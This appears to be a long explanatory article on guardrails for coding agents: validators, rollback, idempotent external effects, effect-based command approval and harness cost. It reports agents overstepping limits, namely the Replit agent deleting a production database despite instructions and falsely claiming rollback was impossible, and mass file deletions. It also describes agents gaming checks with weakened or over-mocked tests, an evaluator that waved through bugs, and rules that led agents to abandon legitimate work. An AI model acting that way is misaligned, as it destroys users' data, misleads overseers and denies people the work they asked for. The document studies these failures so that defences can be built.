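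OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for an older benchmark. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later.

Tests written by models can be worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* had four models write tests from a specification, then ran them on a correct human implementation and on wrong implementations of the same request:

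| Model that wrote the tests | Correct implementation accepted (*s*) | Wrong implementations accepted (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 56% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 49% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 17% |

When *f* is larger than *s*, retrying until the tests pass favors faulty work, and accepting the first attempt would work better. This was the case for Fable 5 and possibly for GPT-5.6, whose margins of error are wide. The figures for wrong implementations come from only 7 to 20 repositories per model. In all of these repositories, the same model had also written a wrong implementation, so shared misunderstandings are a likely cause.

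### Generating validators with Veritas

Most everyday tasks come without a validator, so a harness may have to generate one. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, describe a system that does this before any attempt exists and without a reference solution. Veritas gives a coding agent three things in addition to the task:

- a list of the evidence the validator will be able to read, such as the final files or a database before and after the attempt
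- a searchable library of rules that a task may leave unstated, such as an airline's baggage policy
- nine principles for writing checks, such as judging results instead of implementation details.

One task shows why unstated rules matter. A customer asked for a flight with all the free baggage she was entitled to. Without the library, Claude Code wrote a validator that required zero bags and rejected a correct booking with one. With the library, it found a rule tying the allowance to membership, and its new validator accepted the booking.

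Zhang and colleagues measured how well generated validators agreed with official ones, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When every system used the same model, Veritas scored 0.79 on a customer-service benchmark and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, while the best of seven ordinary harnesses scored 0.73 and 0.39. But with GPT-5.6, OpenAI's own Codex harness did better than Veritas on all three coding and terminal benchmarks tested.

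The remaining mistakes were mostly false rejections. On Terminal-Bench, the validators from Veritas accepted 45% of the reference solutions and 11% of the deliberately damaged ones. In a loop with rollback, a validator like this would delete more than half of the correct attempts. If half of all attempts were correct, about 20% of the accepted work would still be faulty.

Adding more checks can make a validator reject more correct work. If work must pass 20 independent checks and each wrongly fails correct work 3% of the time, the validator accepts only 54% of correct work (0.97²⁰). When Zhang and colleagues removed the writing principles from Veritas, the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work, and the customer-service score fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

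The official validators tended to make the opposite mistake. The DeepSWE benchmark has carefully handwritten checks, which Zhang and colleagues consider the strongest they examined. Yet on 36 of its 106 usable tasks, the reference solution still received a full score after the researchers removed one block of its changes.

### Testing the tests

A harness can test its validator before relying on it, by running it on work whose quality is already known. Zhang and colleagues use several kinds of sample, which in the web shop could look like this:

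| Sample | Example for the SAVE10 discount | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Subtracts $10 before tax, for a total of $108 | Accept |
| Equivalent solution | Gets $108 with differently organized code | Accept |
| No change | Ignores the code, for a total of $120 | Reject |
| Near miss | Subtracts $10 after tax, for a total of $110 | Reject |

They then apply five conditions, which they call gates:

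1. The validator accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some samples and rejects others.
3. If somebody deletes any one of its checks, at least one sample gets a different verdict.
4. A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the sample or the validator is at fault.
5. Three runs give the same verdicts.

The third condition tests whether the samples exercise every part of the validator. If deleting the tax check changes no verdict, none of the samples depin any way on that check, so they can't show whether it works. Passing all five conditions shows only that the validator handles these samples correctly. An agent may still make a mistake that the samples don't include.

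Mutation testing automates the same idea by planting small faults in a working program and counting how many the tests catch. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), human-written test suites caught 56% of planted faults. When agents translated those suites into another language, the new versions caught 49–51%. The 44% that the human-written suites missed is only a rough guide to *f*, because planted faults differ from an agent's real mistakes, but it is much higher than the 10% assumed above.

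Coding agents can also search for gaps in a test suite. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), agents received a programming problem and one reference solution, and looked for inputs on which accepted submissions gave wrong answers. Codex found 589 faulty submissions among 20,375. Five agents together found at least 906, or 4.4%. For each faulty submission, the agents supply an input that makes it fail, which the harness can add to the tests.

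Such audits also find false rejections. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own validators, of which 24 made them reject correct work and 2 made them accept incorrect work.

### Flaky checks

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code. If each of 200 tests fails at random once in 1,000 runs, the suite rejects correct work 18% of the time, and the harness deletes that work. Checks by language models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues ran one benchmark's model judge twice on the same 500 inputs, and its verdict changed on 72 of them even with its randomness setting at zero.

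Running the check again helps only if the harness combines the results sensibly. Suppose a test passes correct code on 95% of runs, and passes code with an intermittent bug on 30%:

| Rule | Correct code accepted | Buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 95.0% | 30.0% |
| Accept if any of three runs passes | 99.99% | 65.7% |
| Accept if at least two of three pass | 99.3% | 21.6% |
| Accept only if all three pass | 85.7% | 2.7% |

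Developers often rerun a failed test until it passes, which works like the second row and more than doubles false acceptances. Taking the majority result of three runs improves both figures. The calculation assumes the runs are independent, so it doesn't apply if they all fail because the same server is down.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving each rerun its own identifier and recording how many runs a test took to pass. A test that often needs several runs to pass should stop triggering rollbacks until somebody repairs it.

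*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) concludes that a test's code often lacks the information needed to tell whether the test is flaky, so a harness has to use observed failures and repeated runs. This limitation also weakens a finding in *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), where an analysis of test code flagged agent-written tests as possibly flaky about 1.4 times as often as human-written ones. The flagged tests often used random values or file I/O, which are still reasonable places to start looking for flakiness.

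### Protecting the checks

Zeng and colleagues note that agents sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task. Tests can also get weaker even when an agent isn't taking a shortcut. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents are more likely than other contributors to modify tests and to add mocks, which are simple stand-ins for real components. A checkout test with a mock payment service can pass even if the real payment code is broken.

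This is another reason to keep the official tests where the agent can't write, as the designs with a separate verifier do. The agent can still write its own tests and propose changes to the official ones, but a proposed change should take effect only after a person or separate process approves it.

Hidden tests catch solutions that work only on the visible examples, but they can also require behavior the agent was never told about. To prevent this in *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng and colleagues base the instructions and the tests on the same source, such as a published language standard. Experienced engineers then compare the instructions with the tests in two rounds of review.

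Human reviewers also miss faulty tests. *Veritas* reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and that the project discarded 68.3% of them. A year later, other researchers found that 26 of the 500 tasks in the final benchmark still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

Reviewing every accepted change would defeat the purpose of an unattended agent, but a reviewer can estimate the share of faulty changes from a random sample, without assuming independence. If the reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen changes and finds no defects, the true share is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Sixty clean reviews therefore put it below 5%, and 300 put it below 1%, provided the reviewer doesn't miss anything. Changes that needed several attempts are more likely to be faulty, so it makes sense to review more of them, but the harness should count these extra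 reviews separately so they don't distort the estimate.

The sample should also include rejected work, because otherwise nobody will notice when the validator deletes correct work. The harness can save each rejected attempt as a patch outside the workspace before it rolls back, so a reviewer who finds that the validator was wrong can restore the work.

When a reviewer finds a defect in accepted work, the checkpoint that introduced it and every later one that contains it are no longer known-good. The harness should mark them so that it doesn't restore them automatically, and the reviewer should add a test that catches the defect. Without that test, the next attempt could make the same mistake and pass again.

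## What can a rollback not undo?

A rollback cannot undo a change that its checkpoint doesn't cover, such as a sent email, a payment, or a deletion on somebody else's server. It can also leave the files inconsistent with a live system that has changed. The harness therefore has to handle external effects separately, preferably before they happen.

### A failed migration

Suppose the web shop's owner asks the agent to replace loyalty points with discount codes. The agent edits `prices.py` and writes a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. It runs the migration on the shop's live database, which is on a hosting company's server, and the migration deletes the column that holds each customer's points. The agent then emails 2,000 customers that their points have become discount codes. The validator runs the tests and two fail, so the harness restores the files.

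| What the agent changed | After the harness restores the files |
|---|---|
| `prices.py` and the migration script | Both are back to their earlier state |
| The live database | The column is still missing, so the shop's account page crashes |
| The database's list of completed migrations | It includes a migration whose script no longer exists |
| Customers' inboxes | They contain 2,000 emails about codes that the shop doesn't accept |

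The live shop still runs the old code, so its account page has been crashing since the migration. The rollback doesn't fix that, because no local snapshot covers the hosting company's server. The rollback also removes the new code that matched the new database.

The next attempt could do more damage. If the harness also restores the agent's context or starts a fresh session, the agent has no record of the email and sends it again because the task still calls for one. Dropping the column a second time would produce an error, but sending a second email does not.

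An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts overwriting a setting, which is safe to repeat, with a request that creates a new entry, which creates a second entry if repeated. Sending an email is not idempotent either, because repeating it sends a second email.

If every attempt sends the email before the validator runs, the retry budget determines how many each customer gets. Let *r* be the chance that the validator rejects an attempt and N the number of attempts allowed. The average number of emails is

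1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(N−1) = (1 − *r*^N) / (1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.5 and three attempts, customers get 1.75 emails on average, and one time in four they get all three.

To prevent this, the harness can keep a log outside the workspace of external effects and refuse to repeat any that are listed. It should write each entry before sending anything, because a crash between sending and recording would otherwise leave no record. After such a crash, it still has to check with the email provider whether the message was sent. Some services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them discard a repeated request. The key has to be tied to the task and the customer and stay the same across attempts, or the service will accept the duplicate.

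The report to the agent should also list the effects that the rollback didn't undo, such as a sent email. Software like AgentRewind never replays old commands, but it doesn't stop the agent from deciding to send the email again.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | The dropped column | The email |
|---|---|---|
| Undo: restore the exact old state | Reload the column from a copy made just before the migration | Impossible |
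| Compensation: perform an opposite action | Create the column again and recalculate points from past orders | Send a correction |
| Isolation: keep the effect inside a copy until it passes a check | Run the migration on a copy of the database | Put the message in an outbox that only the harness can send |
| Prevention: block the action | Give the agent no password for the live database | Give the agent no way to send email |

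Undoing a change gives the best result when it is possible, but the old state of a live system may no longer be the right one. If a migration dropped a column and 30 customers have placed orders since, restoring a full backup would erase those orders. Copying only the missing column back from the backup would keep them.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a pattern for long transactions that relies on compensation. A saga divides a transaction into steps and pairs each one with a compensating action. If the third step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the second and first steps, in that order. This leaves the system in an acceptable state, but not the original one. A customer who gets a refund still sees both the charge and the refund on the bank statement, and a customer who gets a correction has still read the first email. A compensating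 action can also fail halfway, so it should be idempotent too, or a retry might refund the same order twice.

Rolling back a workspace doesn't take back information that a command has already sent to an outside server. If the command sent a password, the owner can change it, but somebody may have used it first.

Isolation avoids these problems as long as the copy is realistic and truly separate. Lyu and colleagues point out that nobody can make a working copy of many live systems, such as a production database or another company's service. A migration that succeeds on a small test database may still fail on the real one.

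Prevention is the most reliable remedy, but somebody else then has to do the blocked work. Asking a person to approve each command is a weak form of prevention, because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

A harness can do more than allow or block an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six other responses: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. In the web shop, the harness could narrow database permissions so that the agent can add columns but not drop them, and defer the email until the tests pass.

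Often the simplest improvement is to leave the steps that a rollback can't undo until last. The agent can write the code, test it on a copy of the database, and leave the old column in place when the new version goes live. The owner can drop the column a month later and send the email once the codes work. The validator can still be wrong, so a person should probably approve any email that goes to every customer.

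### Writing the undo before the action

CoAgent is a system for several agents that work on the same live system at once. It has to reverse changes because two agents' actions can take effect in the wrong order. It requires every tool that changes something to have three parts:

1. `prepare` runs just before the action and saves whatever an undo would need.
2. `exec` performs the action.
3. `reverse` is a script that restores the earlier state, and the software can run it at any time.

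For a tool that deletes a database, `prepare` saves the database's structure and all its rows before the tool runs. The deletion destroys this information, so an agent that tried to write the undo script afterwards would have nothing to restore from.

CoAgent marks some tools as unrecoverable, including those that send external email or make payments. The agents have a fixed order, and the software refuses an unrecoverable call until every earlier agent has finished. It then notifies the waiting agent that it can go ahead. A guardrail for a single agent could similarly hold an email until the validator passes the work. If the validator rejects the work, the guardrail would run the `reverse` scripts from newest to oldest.

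CoAgent deletes the saved data when an agent's session finishes. A guardrail should keep the data for as long as it keeps the matching checkpoint, because someone may find a defect much later.

The three-part design works only if agents can't act outside it. An ordinary shell would let them bypass it, so a separate agent, the ToolSmith, builds their tools. The ToolSmith may read the live system but not change it. When a working agent needs a new tool, it describes what the tool should do or submits a shell command, and the ToolSmith turns this into a tool with its own `prepare` and `reverse`.

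Lyu and colleagues tested this on 71 troubleshooting tasks in Kubernetes, software that runs services across a group of machines. The ToolSmith built 25 tools and found an executable `reverse` for all 12 that changed the system. Agents with these tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary shell. The researchers attribute the gain to the list of tools, which suggested what to check, so the result isn't evidence that undo helps.

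In another test, pairs of agents attempted ten jobs designed to conflict, with ten trials of each. CoAgent finished 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other, but its success rate was about 5 percentage points lower. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly.

One comparison method is closer to a guardrail's rollback. It made agents lock whatever they used, and when two agents blocked each other, it reversed one agent's changes, cleared its context and restarted it. These restarts happened 0.81 times per trial on average and removed nearly all the benefit of working in parallel, leaving a speedup of only 1.04 times. The experiments measured whether whole tasks ended correctly, so they don't show how often a `reverse` script restored the old state exactly.

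Undoing a change also doesn't correct what others have already concluded from it. In one trial without coordination, one agent was replacing a faulty version of a service while another prepared a test copy of the same service. The second agent read the version number before the repair, so its copy used the faulty version, and both agents reported success. CoAgent notifies any agent whose information is outdated, but in five of the 100 trials, the notified agent wrongly decided that the change didn't affect its task.

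### Approving a command after seeing its effects

A command's text often doesn't show what it will do. Running `make clean && make` usually deletes old build files and recompiles the program, but the actual steps are defined in a file called the Makefile. If that file is faulty, the same command could delete the source code and the Git history.

Yan's prototype judged a command only by its error code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a system called Caper that examines the effects instead:

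1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container where the agent works. The container has no network access.
2. It runs the command once and records changed files, attempted connections, reads of protected files, and output. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. It condenses the record into an effects report. The median report is 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record.
4. A second model, the approver, compares the effects with the user's request.
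5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

A rollback can't remove a password that the agent has already passed on, so holding back the output matters. The report includes the type of any password or key that Caper detects, but not its value.

In one test, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which judges commands from the conversation, allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command because data would be lost without a backup. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

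Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which a reasonable request can lead to harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. Wu and colleagues built the second, YoloFS-Ext, by hiding a deletion or an overwrite inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. It has 102 dangerous tasks, each with a "safe twin" that uses the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table shows percentages, and the agent used the same model throughout.

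| Approval method | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 71.6 | – |
| Claude Code's Auto Mode | 14.8 | 62.7 | 3.9 |
| YoloFS: the agent sees the file changes and can undo them | 21.2 | 35.3 | – |
| Caper in place of Auto Mode's classifier | 10.0 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7 | 7.8 | 1.0 |

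The second and fourth rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same harness, agent and approver model. YoloFS-Ext favors Caper by design, because the command text doesn't reveal the harm in its tasks. The smaller improvement on SABER, from 14.8% to 10.0%, probably better indicates how Caper would perform on mixed work. Caper also made agents more cautious on SABER. In the researchers' harness, agents using Caper safely completed 48.6% of tasks, compared with 57.4% without approval, and more often declined or paused to ask the user.

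Caper's main advantage is that it blocks little harmless work. Without the effects report, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It blocked just as many when a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it mentioned, although harm fell to 3.9%. With the observed effects, it blocked one of the 102 twins. In a loop with rollback, blocking safe twins would be false rejections, so observing the effects would save a lot of good work.

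The YoloFS result shows the risk of relying on the agent to undo its own changes. The agent reversed its changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only three of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm.

Caper isolates external effects but doesn't carry them out. In the web shop, the email command would fail because the container has no network, and the report would show the attempted connection. No email would go out even if the approver allowed the command. Wu and colleagues suggest sending network traffic to a recording proxy that returns placeholder answers, so the full request appears in the report. The harness would then need its own step to send the approved message. An outbox provides this step using ordinary files. The agent writes the email to a folder, a rollback deletes it along with the failed work, and the harness sends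 whatever remains after the validator passes.

A command can also behave differently the next time it runs. A malicious tool could detect the sandbox and delay its damage, or spread it over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in these ways.

### Rules that the agent loads itself

An agent can avoid some effects by following better rules. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, derived 15 such rules from 461 records of coding agents' failed runs. For each run, they identified the bad action and described when it happens and what the agent should do instead, then merged the results. Under one rule, the agent must not change a failing test to hide a bug, unless the task is to correct the test. Under another, it must work out exactly which files a command will affect before changing them, and stop if there are unexpectedly many.

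In a test of the rules, Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 100 other tasks, three times each with the rules and three times without. Each task included one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
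| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Some legitimate work refused or abandoned unnecessarily | 0% | 19.3% |
| Everything done correctly | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The drop in completed legitimate work could be due to chance, but the other changes are too large to be chance. The reviewers could see which runs had the rules, which may have influenced their judgments. Every run started from the same software project, and ordinary tasks contain fewer traps, so the rates may be quite different elsewhere.

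With AgentGuard, the agent chooses a category of rules for each instruction and loads the relevant ones into its own context. The rules don't change the agent's permissions or intercept its actions, so AgentGuard is not an external guardrail in the sense used here. More than a quarter of runs still included an abnormal action, which is too many if the action could delete a production database. The rules raised the average cost of a run by only 2.5%, so they make sense as an addition to enforced limits. The harness could also enforce some of the rules itself, for example by listing the files that a deletion would affect and blocking the command if there are too many.

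### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, reported on X that an agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted his production database. He said he had told the agent to make no changes without permission, and that the database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. According to Lemkin, the agent also told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

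Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". He said Replit was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

Separate databases would have been the most useful guardrail, because the agent would have damaged only a copy. Lemkin's instruction was just text in the agent's context, and nothing enforced it. Withholding the production password would have had the intended effect. The backup worked, but the agent's false statement could easily have persuaded a less persistent user to give up. The harness should determine whether a state can be restored, because it can check.

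### The 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online, and the press accounts all appear to rely on the developer's description alone. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* accordingly uses "allegedly" in its headline.

The most detailed of these accounts is InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechRadar's reporting. The developer wanted the agent to repair software that analyzes stock-option prices, working only on copies. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment, which contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like a folder but points to another location, and these pointed to the live files. During the cleanup, the agent treated the junctions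 as ordinary folders and deleted the live files. According to Developpez.com's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the fault was in a script the agent had written.

The agent deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. It also damaged the project's Git repository. The index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents and history were gone. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that Reddit users criticized the lack of a remote backup.

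The agent noticed the damage and told the developer to stop and read its message. Detection and reporting therefore worked, but there was no state to restore. Claude Code's own checkpoints wouldn't have helped, because they don't cover files that only a shell command has touched. A Git repository on the same disk is a poor checkpoint if the agent can delete it. Pushing each commit to a remote repository, or taking disk snapshots that the agent has no permission to remove, would have preserved whatever the developer had saved.

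Isolation would have prevented the loss. The developer had asked for it, but the test environment was full of pointers to live files instead of separate copies. If the agent had worked in a container that held real copies, or one that could only read the live files, the same script would have done no lasting damage. A preview of the deletion could also have stopped it by showing nearly eight times as many files as expected. AgentGuard's rule about checking the affected files requires such a preview, though only the agent would have enforced it.

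Commands that clean up or undo a mistake need the same protection as any other command. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error. The harness could have prevented this by running the restore itself, on a target the agent couldn't choose.

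## When is the extra machinery worth its cost?

Extra machinery is worthwhile when the model often fails without it, or when a single mistake could destroy something valuable. Checkpoints use so few resources that they make sense almost everywhere. Validators, critics and planning agents use many more, and they add little to tasks that the model already does reliably.

### What the machinery costs

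Saving the workspace with fast snapshots adds only a few percent to the running time, so most of the overhead comes from checking. Tests take computing time, critics use tokens, and every rejection makes the agent do more work. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, one critic's review at the end of a task raised the task's cost by no more than a quarter.

Checking every step costs far more. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, trained a small model to score each action that a coding agent proposed. If the score was low, the agent proposed alternatives and the small model picked one. They compared this with checking every step, on 500 bug-fixing tasks with MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent's model:

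| Steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| All, by the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35× |
| All, by a small untrained model | 76.4% | 2.26× |
| 3.4% of steps, by the small trained model | 77.2% | 1.09× |

Dividing the extra cost by the gain in success rate gives the cost of each additional solved task, measured in ordinary runs. This is 0.09 / 0.0173, or about 5 runs, for the trained model, and 1.26 / 0.0093, or about 135 runs, for the untrained model checking every step. These estimates are very uncertain, because the gains are about as large as the variation between repeated runs and Zou and colleagues count the small model as free to run. Still, checking every step more than doubled the cost without a clear improvement.

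Checks also cause delay. A two-minute test suite adds two minutes if it runs once at the end of a task, and half an hour if it runs after each of 15 steps.

A rigid gate can discard correct work. In *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), 22 of 81 runs that hit the time limit had already produced a passing patch. A harness that treats every timeout as a failure would delete those patches, though it could run the tests on them first.

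Gates can also reject correct but unusual solutions, as the overly strict tests in SWE-Bench Pro did. Suppose the web shop's agent stores discount codes in a database table so the owner can add codes without editing the program. If a test checks for a list called `DISCOUNTS` in `prices.py`, the gate will reject the database design, even though it may be better.

Finally, somebody has to maintain the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these become outdated as models improve. For example, Anthropic used to tell Claude to write almost no code comments, because older models often wrote incorrect ones. Newer models don't need that rule, according to its article *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. Outdated instructions can also waste money. claudefa.st quotes Anthropic's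 advice to remove explicit requests for verification from prompts for Claude Opus 5, because they make the model check its work too much.

New features don't necessarily help either. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness. With the same model throughout, the success rate didn't improve significantly, but token use nearly doubled.

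### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) describes a harness that builds whole applications from a short request. Its author, the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran, wanted to stop agents from losing track of long tasks and from praising their own work even when it was obviously mediocre.

The harness divides the work among three agents:

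- The **planner** expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It leaves out most technical details, because a mistake in them would carry over into everything built later.
- The **generator** writes the program one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.
- The **evaluator** opens the running application in a browser and uses it as a person would. It also tests the application's programming interface and the contents of its database.

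Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract". The third sprint of one project had 27 criteria for a single part of the application. After the sprint, the evaluator also grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a detailed report. The generator has Git, but the account includes no mention of automatic rollback, so after a failed sprint the generator seems to have repaired the existing code rather than reverted it.

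Rajasekaran tested the harness with Claude Opus 4.5 on a request for a program that makes retro video games. A single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. The harness's three agents took six hours and cost $200, about 22 times as much.

The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its main feature didn't work: characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the player's input. The harness produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although a character sometimes overlapped with a platform and one wall was too high to jump over. The harness also built much more, because the planner had turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints.

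The evaluator's reports were specific. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a summary of the account, lists two. In one, a tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. The function that fills the whole rectangle existed, but nothing called it. In the other, a request to reorder animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number.

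The evaluator wasn't this good at first. In early runs, it tested too superficially, and it found real bugs but then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. Even then, it missed small layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't tested thoroughly.

In an earlier website design experiment, Anthropic also found that putting the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the criteria had the side effect of pushing designs toward one visual style. Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but Rajasekaran often preferred a version from a middle round over the final one. A harness for this kind of work should therefore keep earlier versions.

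### What Opus 4.6 made unnecessary

Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness, but at first removed too much at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which missing part was responsible. After that, Rajasekaran removed one part at a time.

Some parts had already become unnecessary. An earlier harness for Claude Sonnet 4.5 regularly cleared the agent's context and started a fresh session, because that model hurried to finish when it thought its context was nearly full. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't hurry in this way, so the three-agent harness ran as one continuous session.

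After Claude Opus 4.6 came out during this work, Rajasekaran removed the sprints. The new model could build for more than two hours without having its work divided up. The evaluator then examined the application only after a complete build, instead of after every sprint. Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it the generator started building immediately and produced a program with fewer features.

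The new version built a music production program in about four hours for $124. Its evaluator still found important gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the recording button didn't record anything.

Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth using only on tasks beyond what the model does reliably alone. Most of the application was close to that limit for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 could do more of it unaided, so the evaluator was unnecessary overhead for those parts but still helped with the hardest ones.

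This evidence comes from one team and few runs. On the video game task, the team compared one harness run with one solo run, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The harness also had a longer specification and far more time, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the evaluator contributed. For $200, Anthropic could have run the single agent 22 times and picked the best result.

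### What happens when researchers remove one part at a time

Controlled experiments support part of Rajasekaran's conclusion. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness with parts they could switch on and off. One part makes the model keep a written plan and update it as it works. Another gives it special tools for reading, searching and editing files, instead of only a command line. The table shows the share of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved, with the average cost per task:

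| Model | Plan and special tools | No plan | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 13.6% ($0.02) | 10.2% ($0.03) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 46.6% ($0.25) | 42.4% ($0.35) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 67.8% ($3.31) | 69.4% ($1.11) |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 69.0% ($4.65) | 45.4% ($1.72) |

The smallest model needed both the plan and the special tools. Without a plan, it stopped before editing any file in 69% of runs, compared with 28% with one. For the largest Nemotron model, the plan made no significant difference to the success rate but cut the cost by 30%, mainly because the model rechecked finished work less. The special tools made this model slightly worse and doubled its cost.

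Mistral's results don't fit a simple rule about strong and weak models. With every part switched on, it did as well as the largest Nemotron model, but it lost 23 percentage points without the special tools. On Terminal-Bench, it did somewhat better without them.

Planning may have mattered less here than in Anthropic's project because a bug report already defines what the agent has to fix, while "make a retro game maker" leaves nearly everything undecided.

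Fan and colleagues show that the value of some harness parts depends on the model, though they ran each setting only once per task. They didn't vary the use of independent validators or rollback, so their results don't test those guardrails.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing them. The researchers added one part at a time to a simple harness for ProgramBench, where an agent must recreate a program from its behavior. The most useful addition was a set of specialized helper agents that studied the original program, compared its behavior with the new program's, and reviewed the work before submission. These raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 48.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1% to 49.6%. General-purpose helpers, with roles such as "architecture design", made both models worse. Checking seems to have helped because the helpers could compare the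 work with a real program, although the experiment didn't test that comparison separately from the study and review.

### What Harness-Bench adds

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared complete harnesses in *Harness-Bench*, a benchmark whose revised version has 300 office and programming tasks. They tested seven harnesses with ten models on the 274 tasks that involve no images or other media. Programs checked the finished files and gave partial credit.

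Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. For nine of the ten models, scores with the best and worst harnesses differed by 5 to 9.5 points. The tenth, the fairly small Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 with one harness and 25.9 with another, in which it kept calling tools that didn't exist.

The harness still affected how often strong models completed tasks in full. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but it fully completed between 23% and 32% of tasks, depending on the harness. Each combination of model and harness ran only once per task, so chance could account for several points of that gap.

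Spending more didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about three times as much with the harness Nanobot as with OpenClaw, but completed fewer tasks (24.8% compared with 31.0%). In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the number of tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40 between harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, while success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 points.

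A validator should start from the task's requirements rather than from what the agent produced. In one Harness-Bench failure, an agent had to collect application documents and download a revised résumé and a declaration that was still valid. It downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing, and sent the applicant an unnecessary reminder. It then correctly verified that the downloaded files were intact, but that check didn't reveal the mistake.

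### The case that stronger models need less

If scaffolding (the harness and its extra parts) makes up for a model's weaknesses, it should matter less as those weaknesses disappear. Several results from late 2026 fit this prediction.

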